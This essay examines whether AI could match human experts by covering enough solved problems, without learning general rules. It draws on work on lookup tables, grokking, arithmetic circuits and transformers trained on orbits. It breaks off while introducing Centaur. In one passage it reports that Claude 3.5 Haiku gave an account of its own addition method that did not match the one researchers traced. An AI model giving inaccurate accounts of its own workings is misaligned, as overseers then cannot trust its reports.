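# Can AI match human experts by covering enough solved problems, without learning general rules?

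## The claim and the background it needs

The coverage thesis is the claim that AI can match human experts without inferring the general rules of the world, once its training data covers enough economically valuable problems. Coverage is the share of problems in a given kind of work that are sufficiently similar to solved problems in the training data. A general rule is a compact description of how a domain works that gives correct answers even for problems very different from the examples the learner inferred it from.

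In financial modelling, for example, an analyst reads a company's accounts and builds a spreadsheet that projects its revenue, costs and cash over several years, usually to value the company. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build such models for AI training. Each participant builds one model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*. If all of them kept to that rate, they would produce about five thousand models a year.

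Suppose OpenAI trains a model on all five thousand examples and gives it the accounts of a company that appears in none of them. The company sells software by subscription, and its customers pay a year in advance, so cash arrives well before the accounts show it as revenue. Someone who understands why accountants spread that revenue over the year will handle it correctly here and at a gym or an airline. A model that has processed two hundred subscription companies may also handle it correctly, by doing what the bankers did in those cases. For this company, the two spreadsheets could be identical. A difference would show only at a company whose early payments resemble nothing in the five thousand examples. Much of the dispute is about how often such companies turn up and what it would cost to add them to the training data.

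### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and books. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that follows, and training changes the weights to lower the average loss, where the loss at each position is −log₂ *p*. The loss is one bit if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gave it 1/8. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it. It also includes accounting textbooks and annual reports, so the model has already learned something about finance before it trains on the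 bankers' examples.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. Developers collect requests paired with the responses an expert would give, and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. The content of the demonstrations matters a good deal. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has many finished Excel models but no record of how analysts build them. Collecting more finished models would only increase the quantity of data, while step-by-step recordings of analysts building them would add a skill that the data lacked.

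In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times without a demonstration to copy. An automatic check accepts or rejects each result, and training makes the accepted attempts more probable. For a financial model, the check might compare the final valuation with a banker's and allow some tolerance. The problems are set in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, with tasks and a grader. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of simulated disaster relief, where an agent can fail a thousand times without harming anyone and gradually improve its plans. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers must build most RL tasks from scratch, as SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* points out. They started with mathematics, which is easy to grade, and have since moved into fields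 such as healthcare and financial modelling.

RLVR also yields much less information than pretraining for the same computation. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the verdict carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂ (1−*p*) bits, which reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an attempt at a task near the limit of current ability takes more than a million tokens, so the model receives less than one bit per million tokens. That is roughly a millionth of what pretraining yields for the same computation. However, a bit about whether a whole valuation came out right may be far more useful than a bit about the next word in a forum post. Still, the long tasks on which RLVR is least efficient are also the ones for which employers pay experts the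 most.

Developers freeze a model's weights once training ends. The released model can still learn from material in the prompt or session, which is called in-context learning, but this does not change its weights.

The training distribution is the range of examples used in all this training and how often each kind appears. Suppose the bankers' 5,000 models cover 3,500 manufacturers and retailers, 1,400 software companies and 100 banks, but no mining company that has yet to sell any ore. Another manufacturer would resemble many of these examples, while another bank would resemble only a few. Banks are also awkward to model because borrowing and lending are their business, so the usual separation of operations from financing doesn't work. The mining company is outside the bankers' examples, although the pretraining text surely included something about mines.

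The definition of coverage depends heavily on what "sufficiently similar" means. If a problem counts as covered because the model solved it, the thesis is true by definition. To test it fairly, researchers have to choose a measure of similarity before they look at the scores.

### A pipeline for missing skills

The clearest statement of the thesis is a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. It answers an essay of August 2025, Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which attributes much of recent AI progress to better-targeted data and doubts that experts could ever cover every task by hand at a bearable cost. The commenter set out an opposite hypothesis, in which AI companies operate a pipeline with three steps:

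1. Identify economically valuable skills that current models lack.
2. Collect data or build training environments for those skills.
3. Include them in the next large training run, so that the next models have the skills.

Then the companies start again with whatever is still missing. The commenter conceded that such a system would remain far less efficient than a human brain, and so would not count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. It might still automate most jobs within a decade or so, and then automate new jobs as they appeared. None of these three steps requires the model to work out how a business or a hospital functions, because the people running the pipeline supply that knowledge, one skill at a time.

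The commenter also makes three arguments of a different kind. First, models already generalise somewhat to skills outside their training. The commenter's example was Claude, a model from Anthropic, which was getting better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. With enough varied training, models might need less and less extra data for each new skill, until a few examples sufficed, as with people. Second, AI already speeds up programming, and therefore the pipeline itself. A company that automated the whole loop might acquire new skills faster than a person does, even if each round of training was wasteful. Third, if present learning methods fall short, faster AI research might lead sooner to better ones.

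The coverage thesis itself is only the three-step pipeline. The escape-velocity argument is that coverage will eventually produce a learner that no longer needs coverage, and the argument from faster research is that someone will replace the method. A reader could find either argument convincing and still reject the pipeline.

The commenter did not claim to know which hypothesis was closer to the truth, and gave the pipeline "substantial weight". The commenter wanted numbers on how much it would cost to give every major occupation the treatment that mathematics and programming were getting, how fast that cost would fall, and whether models were generalising more widely as they grew. The last is hard for outsiders to measure because AI companies disclose little about their training data.

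### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most paid expert work consists of kinds of problem that recur.
2. Developers can turn these into training data at a cost the work repays.
3. A model trained on a kind of problem solves new instances of it at expert level.
4. Developers can split what remains into covered parts, leave the model to learn it during the work, or ignore it as too rare.

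If all four hold, AI can match human experts in most paid work without inferring general rules. A kind of problem is a set of problems that people solve in the same way, such as valuing subscription businesses. An instance is one problem of that kind, such as valuing a particular subscription business from this year's accounts.

Premise 1 looks safest for work that arrives in standard form, such as accounts and tax returns. It looks weaker when we consider everything a job involves. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman discusses radiologists, who spend less time reading images than on other activities, such as talking to patients and colleagues. Those conversations may also fall into recurring kinds, but nobody has catalogued them, and a model trained only on scans would cover less than half of a radiologist's day.

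The cost in premise 2 consists of the labour of building tasks and the computing power for training on them. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* argues that computing power accounts for most of the cost, so developers could expand RL to the scale of pretraining without raising the total much. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion because its business is building RL environments. It concedes that the expansion would need far more environments than exist, all with tasks that a program can score.

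Forethought judges that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. Whether this counts against premise 3 depends on what fails to generalise. If training on subscription companies does little to help a model value mines, developers have more kinds of problem to cover, which makes premise 2 harder to satisfy but doesn't affect premise 3. Premise 3 fails only if a model that has trained on hundreds of subscription companies still values the next one badly.

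Premise 4 matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. The LessWrong writer Noosphere89 quotes John Wentworth's recollection of a mortgage start-up that wanted to automate loan approvals. The company expected that at least 90% of approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, would be feasible to automate, and it was right. But it still needed people for most loans, because most had at least one uncommon complication, such as alimony income, an ex-spouse on the title or a roof repair in progress. When a loan needed a person, the company couldn't give an instant answer, which had been most of the point of automating.

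Suppose a loan involves *n* conditions and the system covers each with probability *c*, independently of the others. It can then complete a share *cⁿ* of loans without help. With *c* = 0.9, that share is about 35% for loans with ten conditions and 12% for loans with twenty. To complete 90% of the twenty-condition loans, the system would have to cover about 99.5% of conditions. Real oddities are not independent, and where they cluster in the same few loans, the system can complete a larger share. Even so, a system can cover a large share of problems and complete a much smaller share of whole jobs, so whether a problem is too rare to matter depends on the job.

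Splitting the work into covered parts can also lose what is learned along the way. Newman describes what a programmer picks up during one subtask: a handy trick for testing, an insight into the data, or a small nudge that, together with twenty others, leads to a rethink of the whole approach. If a separate AI agent does each subtask and its memory disappears afterwards, all of that is lost. Learning during the work would avoid the loss, but it would require in-context learning or some method of updating weights after release, and either takes the argument somewhat beyond coverage.

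### Three separate questions

Disputes about the thesis often conflate three questions. The first is whether coverage *could* suffice, which depends on how many kinds of problem an occupation holds, how quickly new kinds appear, and what it costs to cover one. This question applies even to a machine that only matches new cases to old ones. The second is whether current models work that way. The possibilities range from a lookup table, which stores an answer to each question and can answer nothing else, to a model that has extracted the rule and applies it. A theory by Tom Cunningham starts from the lookup table. The third is whether training on broad coverage *causes* models to learn rules, and the answer might be yes for arithmetic and no for office politics.

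Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Someone may think that matching would be enough for bookkeeping, and also that today's models do more than match. A good score on unfamiliar accounts does not show whether a model is only matching, since it might have used close precedents or worked out how revenue and cash relate. Confusing the two questions matters most for premise 3. If a model solves new instances *because* it has inferred the rule, the premise is true and AI may well match the experts, but we can no longer conclude that it does so "without inferring general rules".

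Those who expect coverage to suffice think the three-step pipeline can keep running until little valuable work lies outside it. Those who expect it to stall take the need for so much expert labour as a sign that something is missing. Millidge thinks the missing part is the core of learning itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who stresses how much people learn on the job, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had long expected the supply of human expert data to be a significant bottleneck. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has a similar but broader objection. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative is to build systems around a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and of how that state changes. People who find the escape-velocity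 argument persuasive expect enough coverage to produce rule-learning by itself, which would remove the need to choose between the two. Forethought holds that developers need to cover only AI research, and only well enough for AI to invent a learning method with high sample efficiency, meaning one that needs few examples to reach a given level of skill. Other occupations would then no longer require millions of examples each.

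## Looking up an answer, interpolating and applying a rule

The extreme case of coverage is a machine that stores a reply to everything anyone could say to it. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), as part of an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and keep those in which one side's replies make sense throughout. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the next sentence, and so on until the hour is over.

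The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compared the machine to a man who looks like a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on how good they are.

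The coverage thesis is not about intelligence, however, and an employer may be quite content with an unintelligent machine that produces good valuations. If anything, Block's machine supports the thesis, since it shows that complete coverage would need no rules, although the size of the table is a problem.

Block roughly estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10³⁰. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour has room for a hundred. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

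Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked instead how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. He assumed that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second (200 words a minute at five bits a word), so there are about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations lasting *t* seconds. If each takes up at least one bit, a store of *N* bits can cover conversations of at most (log₂ *N*)/16.7 seconds. A store as large as the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could cover 37 seconds. Allowing time for signals to cross the store reduces this to 27 seconds, and a store one mile in radius with a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover less than six. Doubling the size of a store lengthens the conversation by only one bit, or 0.06 seconds.

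Block had anticipated this objection, and replied that his argument needed only a logically possible machine. That is a fair reply in a dispute about what "intelligence" means, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build the table. He also suggested a smaller hybrid that combined a few stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. He conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

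McDermott (2013) questions the verdict about the toaster in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He points out that a programmer with a working model of a human mind could convert it into a table automatically, as a kind of optimisation, so nobody would have to write the replies by hand. It is hard to say at what point in the conversion the intelligence would have disappeared.

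Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), stresses that the lookup table is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He reports an argument that if a *compact* program could hold the same conversation, we would have to explain its compactness by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson is reluctant to draw conclusions about consciousness from this, but it matters for the coverage thesis because a system that gives far more correct answers than it has room to store must be exploiting some regularity among them.

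### What fits into a trillion parameters

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition*, people build calculators as giant lookup tables of sums and argue about why the machines still can't add in general. One camp believes the tables are too small.

A lookup table for adding two numbers of up to ten digits needs 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. A schoolchild needs the 100 sums of two single digits and a procedure: add the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the 1 if there is one, and repeat for the next column to the left. The same sums and procedure work for numbers of any length.

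A language model with about 10¹² parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At about 34 bits per entry, the whole table takes 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, about 200 million times more than the model could hold if it contained nothing else. The training data is also too small, since thirty trillion tokens of nothing but ten-digit sums would include fewer than one in ten million of them. A model that reliably adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers is therefore not looking up the answers.

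We can't draw that conclusion with three-digit numbers, because there are only a million such sums and a table of them would fit into less than a millionth of the model. But professional problems are usually more like the ten-digit case. A company's accounts contain hundreds of figures, and almost no two companies have all the same ones, so a model that values an unfamiliar company well has not retrieved a finished valuation.

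It may still be interpolating, which means combining the answers to similar known cases. Suppose income tax is 20% on the first 50,000 and 40% on anything above that. Applying this rule gives the correct tax on any income, such as 8,000 on 40,000 and 14,000 on 60,000. A straight line through those two cases gives a tax of 11,000 on 50,000, when the correct tax is 10,000. On 200,000, the line gives 56,000, when the correct tax is 70,000.

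If we add a known case at every 10,000 up to 100,000, lines between neighbouring cases give the exact tax on any income in that range, and extending the last line gives the correct tax of 70,000 on the income of 200,000. The method would fail only if there were a higher tax band and we had no examples from it. So with enough well-placed cases, interpolation can give exactly the same answers as the rule over the range that matters.

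The border between rules and tables is also blurred. The school method contains a table of 100 sums, but it is a rule because its procedure can reuse that table indefinitely. Interpolation depends on what counts as similar. A model that grouped companies by industry would place a gym among other gyms. If it grouped them by when their customers pay, it would place the gym beside the subscription software company, and its measure of similarity would then include part of the accounting rule.

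Even so, we can measure how the three methods differ in size and in where they are correct. A lookup table is correct only on its stored cases and grows with each new one. Interpolation is correct near its stored cases, and needs more of them where the answers change abruptly. A rule stays the same size however many cases it is applied to, and remains correct far from the examples.

### Plus and quus

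A finite set of correct answers always fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation, quus. If *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*, and otherwise it is 5. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has given the same answers whether they meant plus or quus. PhilPapers' *kripkenstein on meaning* describes the resulting challenge, which is to explain what makes a person's "+" stand for addition. The answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 if the person means plus and 5 if they mean quus, and we cannot tell which from their past sums.

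The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the commonsense view that the person grasped a specific rule in the past, and that this rule determines the correct answer now. Kripke asked which fact about the person makes that rule the rule for plus. *Rule Following* objects to citing what the person is disposed to say, because a disposition, unlike a rule, does not determine which answers are *correct*.

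The coverage thesis raises a more practical question about what a model will answer in cases that nobody has tested. Quus agrees with plus on small or common numbers, and some language models have behaved similarly. Varoquaux (2024), in *Do AIs reason or recite*, discusses a conjecture by Thomas McCoy and colleagues about why a model might be very good at computing (9/5)*x* + 32 but not (7/5)*x* + 31. People constantly use the first formula to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no particular use. A tester who tried only temperature conversions would have thought that the model could evaluate linear formulas. Newer models are much better at such calculations, but a tester could make the same mistake with any model and any test.

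A behavioural test can therefore rule out particular rivals to a rule, but not all of them. Ten thousand correct sums with numbers below 57 are no evidence against quus, while one correct sum with larger numbers refutes it. The tester has to think of a plausible rival and find a problem on which the two rules give different answers, as researchers do when they test models with altered rules. The same limit applies to tests of human experts. An accountant's exam results also fit endless deviant rules, but we trust the accountant because we expect people to settle on rules like plus. With a neural network, we can examine whether training favours such rules, and sometimes work out from the weights what the network computes.

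### How a network comes to add

Power, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks soon reproduced all the entries they had trained on, but did badly on the missing ones. When the team kept training them, the networks eventually filled in the missing entries correctly. In one experiment, a network learned the half of the table it was trained on in under a thousand steps, but needed almost a million to get the other half right. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

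Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. This clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The team trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

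For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Its error on them fell almost to zero, while its error on unseen pairs stayed high. Over the next 8,000 passes, its results on the unseen pairs barely improved, although a different mechanism was forming in the weights alongside the memorised answers. By about 14,000 passes, the memorised answers had faded and the network got almost all the unseen pairs right.

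1. It converts each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* with the identity cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β* and the matching one for sines. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and since a full turn leads back to the start, multiples of 113 drop out.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

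A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well, since with *k* = 1 a number one away from the correct answer still scores 0.998. The network used five values of *k* and added up the scores, which made the correct answer stand out. The network failed when the researchers removed these five components, but removing the rest did no harm. The same calculation handles every pair, so it gives us much better grounds for predicting the network's answers on untested pairs than a list of correct sums would.

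Varma, Shah, Kenton and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the network switches from memorising to the trigonometric routine because of weight decay, a part of training that penalises large weights. Each additional memorised answer requires somewhat larger weights, whereas the routine needs the same weights for four thousand pairs as for twelve thousand. Memorising therefore incurs the smaller penalty when there are few examples, and the routine does above some critical number. The team predicted that a network which had already switched would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough sample, and found that it did. Power and colleagues had found that the time to generalise is very sensitive to the share of cases used in training. For one operation, when this share was between 25% and 30%, each percentage point less made the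 network take 40 to 50% longer.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's parable, because adding training data sometimes leads a network to learn a rule for calculating answers, which adding entries to a lookup table never does. But the conditions were very favourable. A short, exact rule existed, the training data held almost a third of all possible cases, and the network went through them thousands of times. Nobody could collect that large a share of all possible company accounts, for example.

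Memorisation does not always come first either. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on invented languages. One language had sixty words in six classes of ten, and every sentence followed one of two fixed sequences of classes. A model that assigns equal probability to all sixty words needs 6 log₂ 60 ≈ 35.4 bits to encode a six-word sentence. A model that has learned the grammar but memorised no particular sentences needs 1 + 6 log₂ 10 ≈ 20.9 bits. If a model encodes a training sentence in fewer bits than that, it must have memorised something about that sentence.

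Early in training, the models approached 20.9 bits on familiar and unfamiliar sentences at the same time, so they were learning the grammar from the start. Over a million steps, the two larger models then fell below 20.9 bits on the familiar sentences and got worse on the unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the proposal by Morris and colleagues (2026) that models begin to generalise only when their capacity for memorising is full.

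The tasks may explain the difference from grokking. Each invented word appears in many sentences, so even a rough idea of its class helps immediately, whereas a half-formed trigonometric routine helps very little. If the result holds for larger models, training repeatedly on a small set of expert examples could damage a rule the model had already learned, and new examples would help more than further passes through old ones.

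### Shortcuts and exceptions

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and it is less clear that they learn a single routine for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons that several models use for short sums. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. No single neuron determines the sum. The model produces the correct answer because more of the patterns favour it than favour any other number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both memorisation and a robust algorithm. It resembles the bag of tricks in Block's hybrid.

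Two papers from 2025 found more structure in how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method closely related to the clock-face routine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one instead of the method they had traced.

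This calculation seems to use all three ways of answering. The rough estimate resembles interpolation, the last digit comes from something like the schoolchild's table, and combining them resembles applying a rule because it works for many pairs of numbers. The component for the last digits was also active when the model worked out the date of a journal from its volume number, so it was not limited to questions phrased as sums. These studies cover answers that a model gives in a single step. A model that writes out its working can follow the school method column by column, and then needs its internal shortcuts only for sums of single digits.

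Grammar seems to involve a similar mixture. German has six forms of the singular definite article for twelve combinations of gender and case, so *der* can mark a masculine subject or a feminine indirect object. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing*, looked for changes to a model's weights that would replace one article with another in only one combination. In six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, these changes often affected unrelated combinations too, and they involved many of the same neurons. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. I would expect some overlap even in a model that follows the rule, since it still has to produce the same word *der*, but if the rule were strict, the changes should not affect unrelated combinations so widely.

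*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this mixture mathematically. English speakers need both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". In the paper's model, every training example is a random point **x** in *d* dimensions with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − *ε*, the label follows a rule, the sign of **w** · **x**, where **w** is a hidden direction shared by all examples. With probability *ε*, a coin toss decides the label, which makes it a fact that nobody could derive. The learner isn't told which labels follow the rule, but it has to apply the rule to new points and also recall the facts.

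A linear model, which has one weight per dimension, cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. Even if it found the hidden direction exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels were set by coin tosses unrelated to the rule. A model with many more parameters can use part of its representation for the rule and the rest for the exceptions. In an example from Farné and colleagues, one label in ten is random and there are about 2.2 training examples per dimension, so even the best possible learner misclassifies 20.1% of new points. One of the large models reached 20.3% at its best setting, and at some settings it recalled the facts almost perfectly and still generalised well.

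Once examples are plentiful, doubling their number halves the best possible learner's error on the rule, but no number of examples helps with a fact that is missing from all of them. Expert work requires many rules and many facts. A banker can apply the principle that revenue follows delivery to a company no banker has ever modelled, but has to be told or look up the tax rate on a particular kind of fund in Luxembourg.

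The rules in these experiments are also narrow. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock gets nearly every pair right but has no method for a 114-hour clock. A model trained on the bankers' spreadsheets might likewise learn an exact routine for spreading prepaid revenue over the year without representing why customers pay in advance or what would make them stop, much as a network can predict planetary orbits without having the law of gravitation. Such a routine would be enough for many valuations. The network would also have learned a rule from data the developers bought for coverage, because with enough subscription companies in the training data, one routine can take up less of the network's capacity than hundreds of remembered cases.

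## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. With enough observations of a planet, astronomers could fit its ellipse and predict where it would be years later, but they couldn't explain why the paths were ellipses. Isaac Newton did so later in the century, with a law for the force between the sun and a planet:

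*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The force continually changes the planet's velocity, and Kepler's ellipses follow from that. The tides and the paths of cannonballs also follow from the same law, though nobody could have worked them out from the ellipses.

As long as the sun's mass stays the same, a fitted orbit and Newton's law predict the same positions for a planet, so we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which one somebody is using. The predictions would differ if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. If we had only fitted the orbit, we would still expect the planet to come back to the same place a year later. Under Newton's law, a planet on a circular orbit around a sun of mass *M* has a speed *v* with *v*² = *GM*/*r*, and it escapes if *v*² is at least 2*GM*/*r*. Halving *M* lowers this threshold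 to exactly the planet's existing *v*², so the planet would never return.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two a transformer learns. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They left out the weak pull between planets, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals, treated each interval as a token, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

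The transformer's predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an *R*² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. A high *R*² is fairly easy to reach because planets move little from one week to the next, but even at 100 steps ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.

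To find out what lay behind these predictions, the team examined how the transformer learned something new. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and the kinds of guess it tends to make are its inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, everything about an orbit depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had learned this mechanics should therefore generalise from one orbit to others in a similar state, even on an unfamiliar task. The team's inductive bias probe tests for this in four steps:

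1. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state. For the orbits, each task had 100 examples, and the answers were a random linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on these examples and record its answers for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 such tasks, and measure how well the model's answer for one orbit predicts its answer for another.
4. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

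The probe tests for a pattern across tasks rather than marking each answer right or wrong, because many functions can fit the same hundred examples. The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were nearly the same.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the forces themselves. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted each of five samples of the predicted forces. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance.

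A formula search returns something even when the predictions follow no formula, so these results don't mean that the network had stored five laws of gravity. The search itself worked, though, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the team applied it to an oracle's predictions. The oracle interpolated from the two known cases with the most similar states, and it contained no physics beyond the choice of which quantities to compare. So the transformer's problem was more its poor measure of similarity than its reliance on similar cases.

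The team also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and the true force at ten of 450 points, without being told that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. The masses within a solar system are constant, so a physicist who recognised the numbers as forces could calculate the rest from just one of them. Most of the models' answers were poor, although many textbooks on the internet state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

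Results from the board game Othello are more encouraging. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, after which its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. It did no better than the same network without any training on Othello games, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network had still evidently learned a good deal about the board. When the team fine-tuned both networks to judge which colour had more tiles, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues found signs that the models they trained group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that the original training required.

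### How to get forces out of a transformer

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up of the orbit experiment caused the failure, and they tried three changes.

The first concerned the 7,000 intervals. The model represented each interval as a list of numbers, which was random at the start of training, so the lists for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, Liu's team could recover a planet's coordinates from these lists with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a model that represents positions badly can't compute distances well. Using fewer intervals helped, and so did feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

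With ordinary numbers, however, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. The team's second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the one with intervals, whatever the amount of training data.

These two changes still didn't produce Newton's law. When the model could use 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse more precisely (*R*² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The third change limited the model to the last two positions, and it then encoded the force more precisely (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

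We can see why from the equation of motion. If **r** is the planet's position and Δ*t* is a short interval of time, then

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

where **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the model has to work out the acceleration. With a hundred positions it can fit the curve and extend it.

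Trained on the same simulated orbits, the model therefore learned one method or the other depending on how much of the past it could use. This suggests that transformers can represent forces, and that the original failure was not simply due to a shortage of data. But the researchers had in effect built in the assumption that only the present position and velocity matter, which is a substantial part of what Newton discovered. They had also simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass. In the original experiment, the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. A model restricted to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately, because two positions of a planet don't reveal how heavy its sun is.

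Liu and colleagues also tested only whether a weighted sum of the model's internal activity matches the force. The match shows that the activity contains information about the force, but not that the model would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe was designed to measure. They speculate that a model that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training.

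On familiar orbits, the ellipse-fitting model predicted better far into the future, because a curve through a hundred points is less sensitive to small errors. Anyone who wanted accurate positions would prefer it, which is good evidence for the coverage thesis. Training also didn't penalise ellipse-fitting, since every planet in both experiments followed an ellipse. Neither team trained on orbits around suns that lose mass, which would have penalised it and might have led the model to learn forces even with a long record.

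### Predicting choices without the task

Psychology has no equivalent of Newton's law, so it is harder to say what a model that predicts human choices is missing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented such a model in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million decisions that people had made in psychological experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they proposed the resulting model, also called Centaur, as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. The model predicts behaviour in 160 experiments, and its predictions also hold for new participants and for some tasks outside its training.

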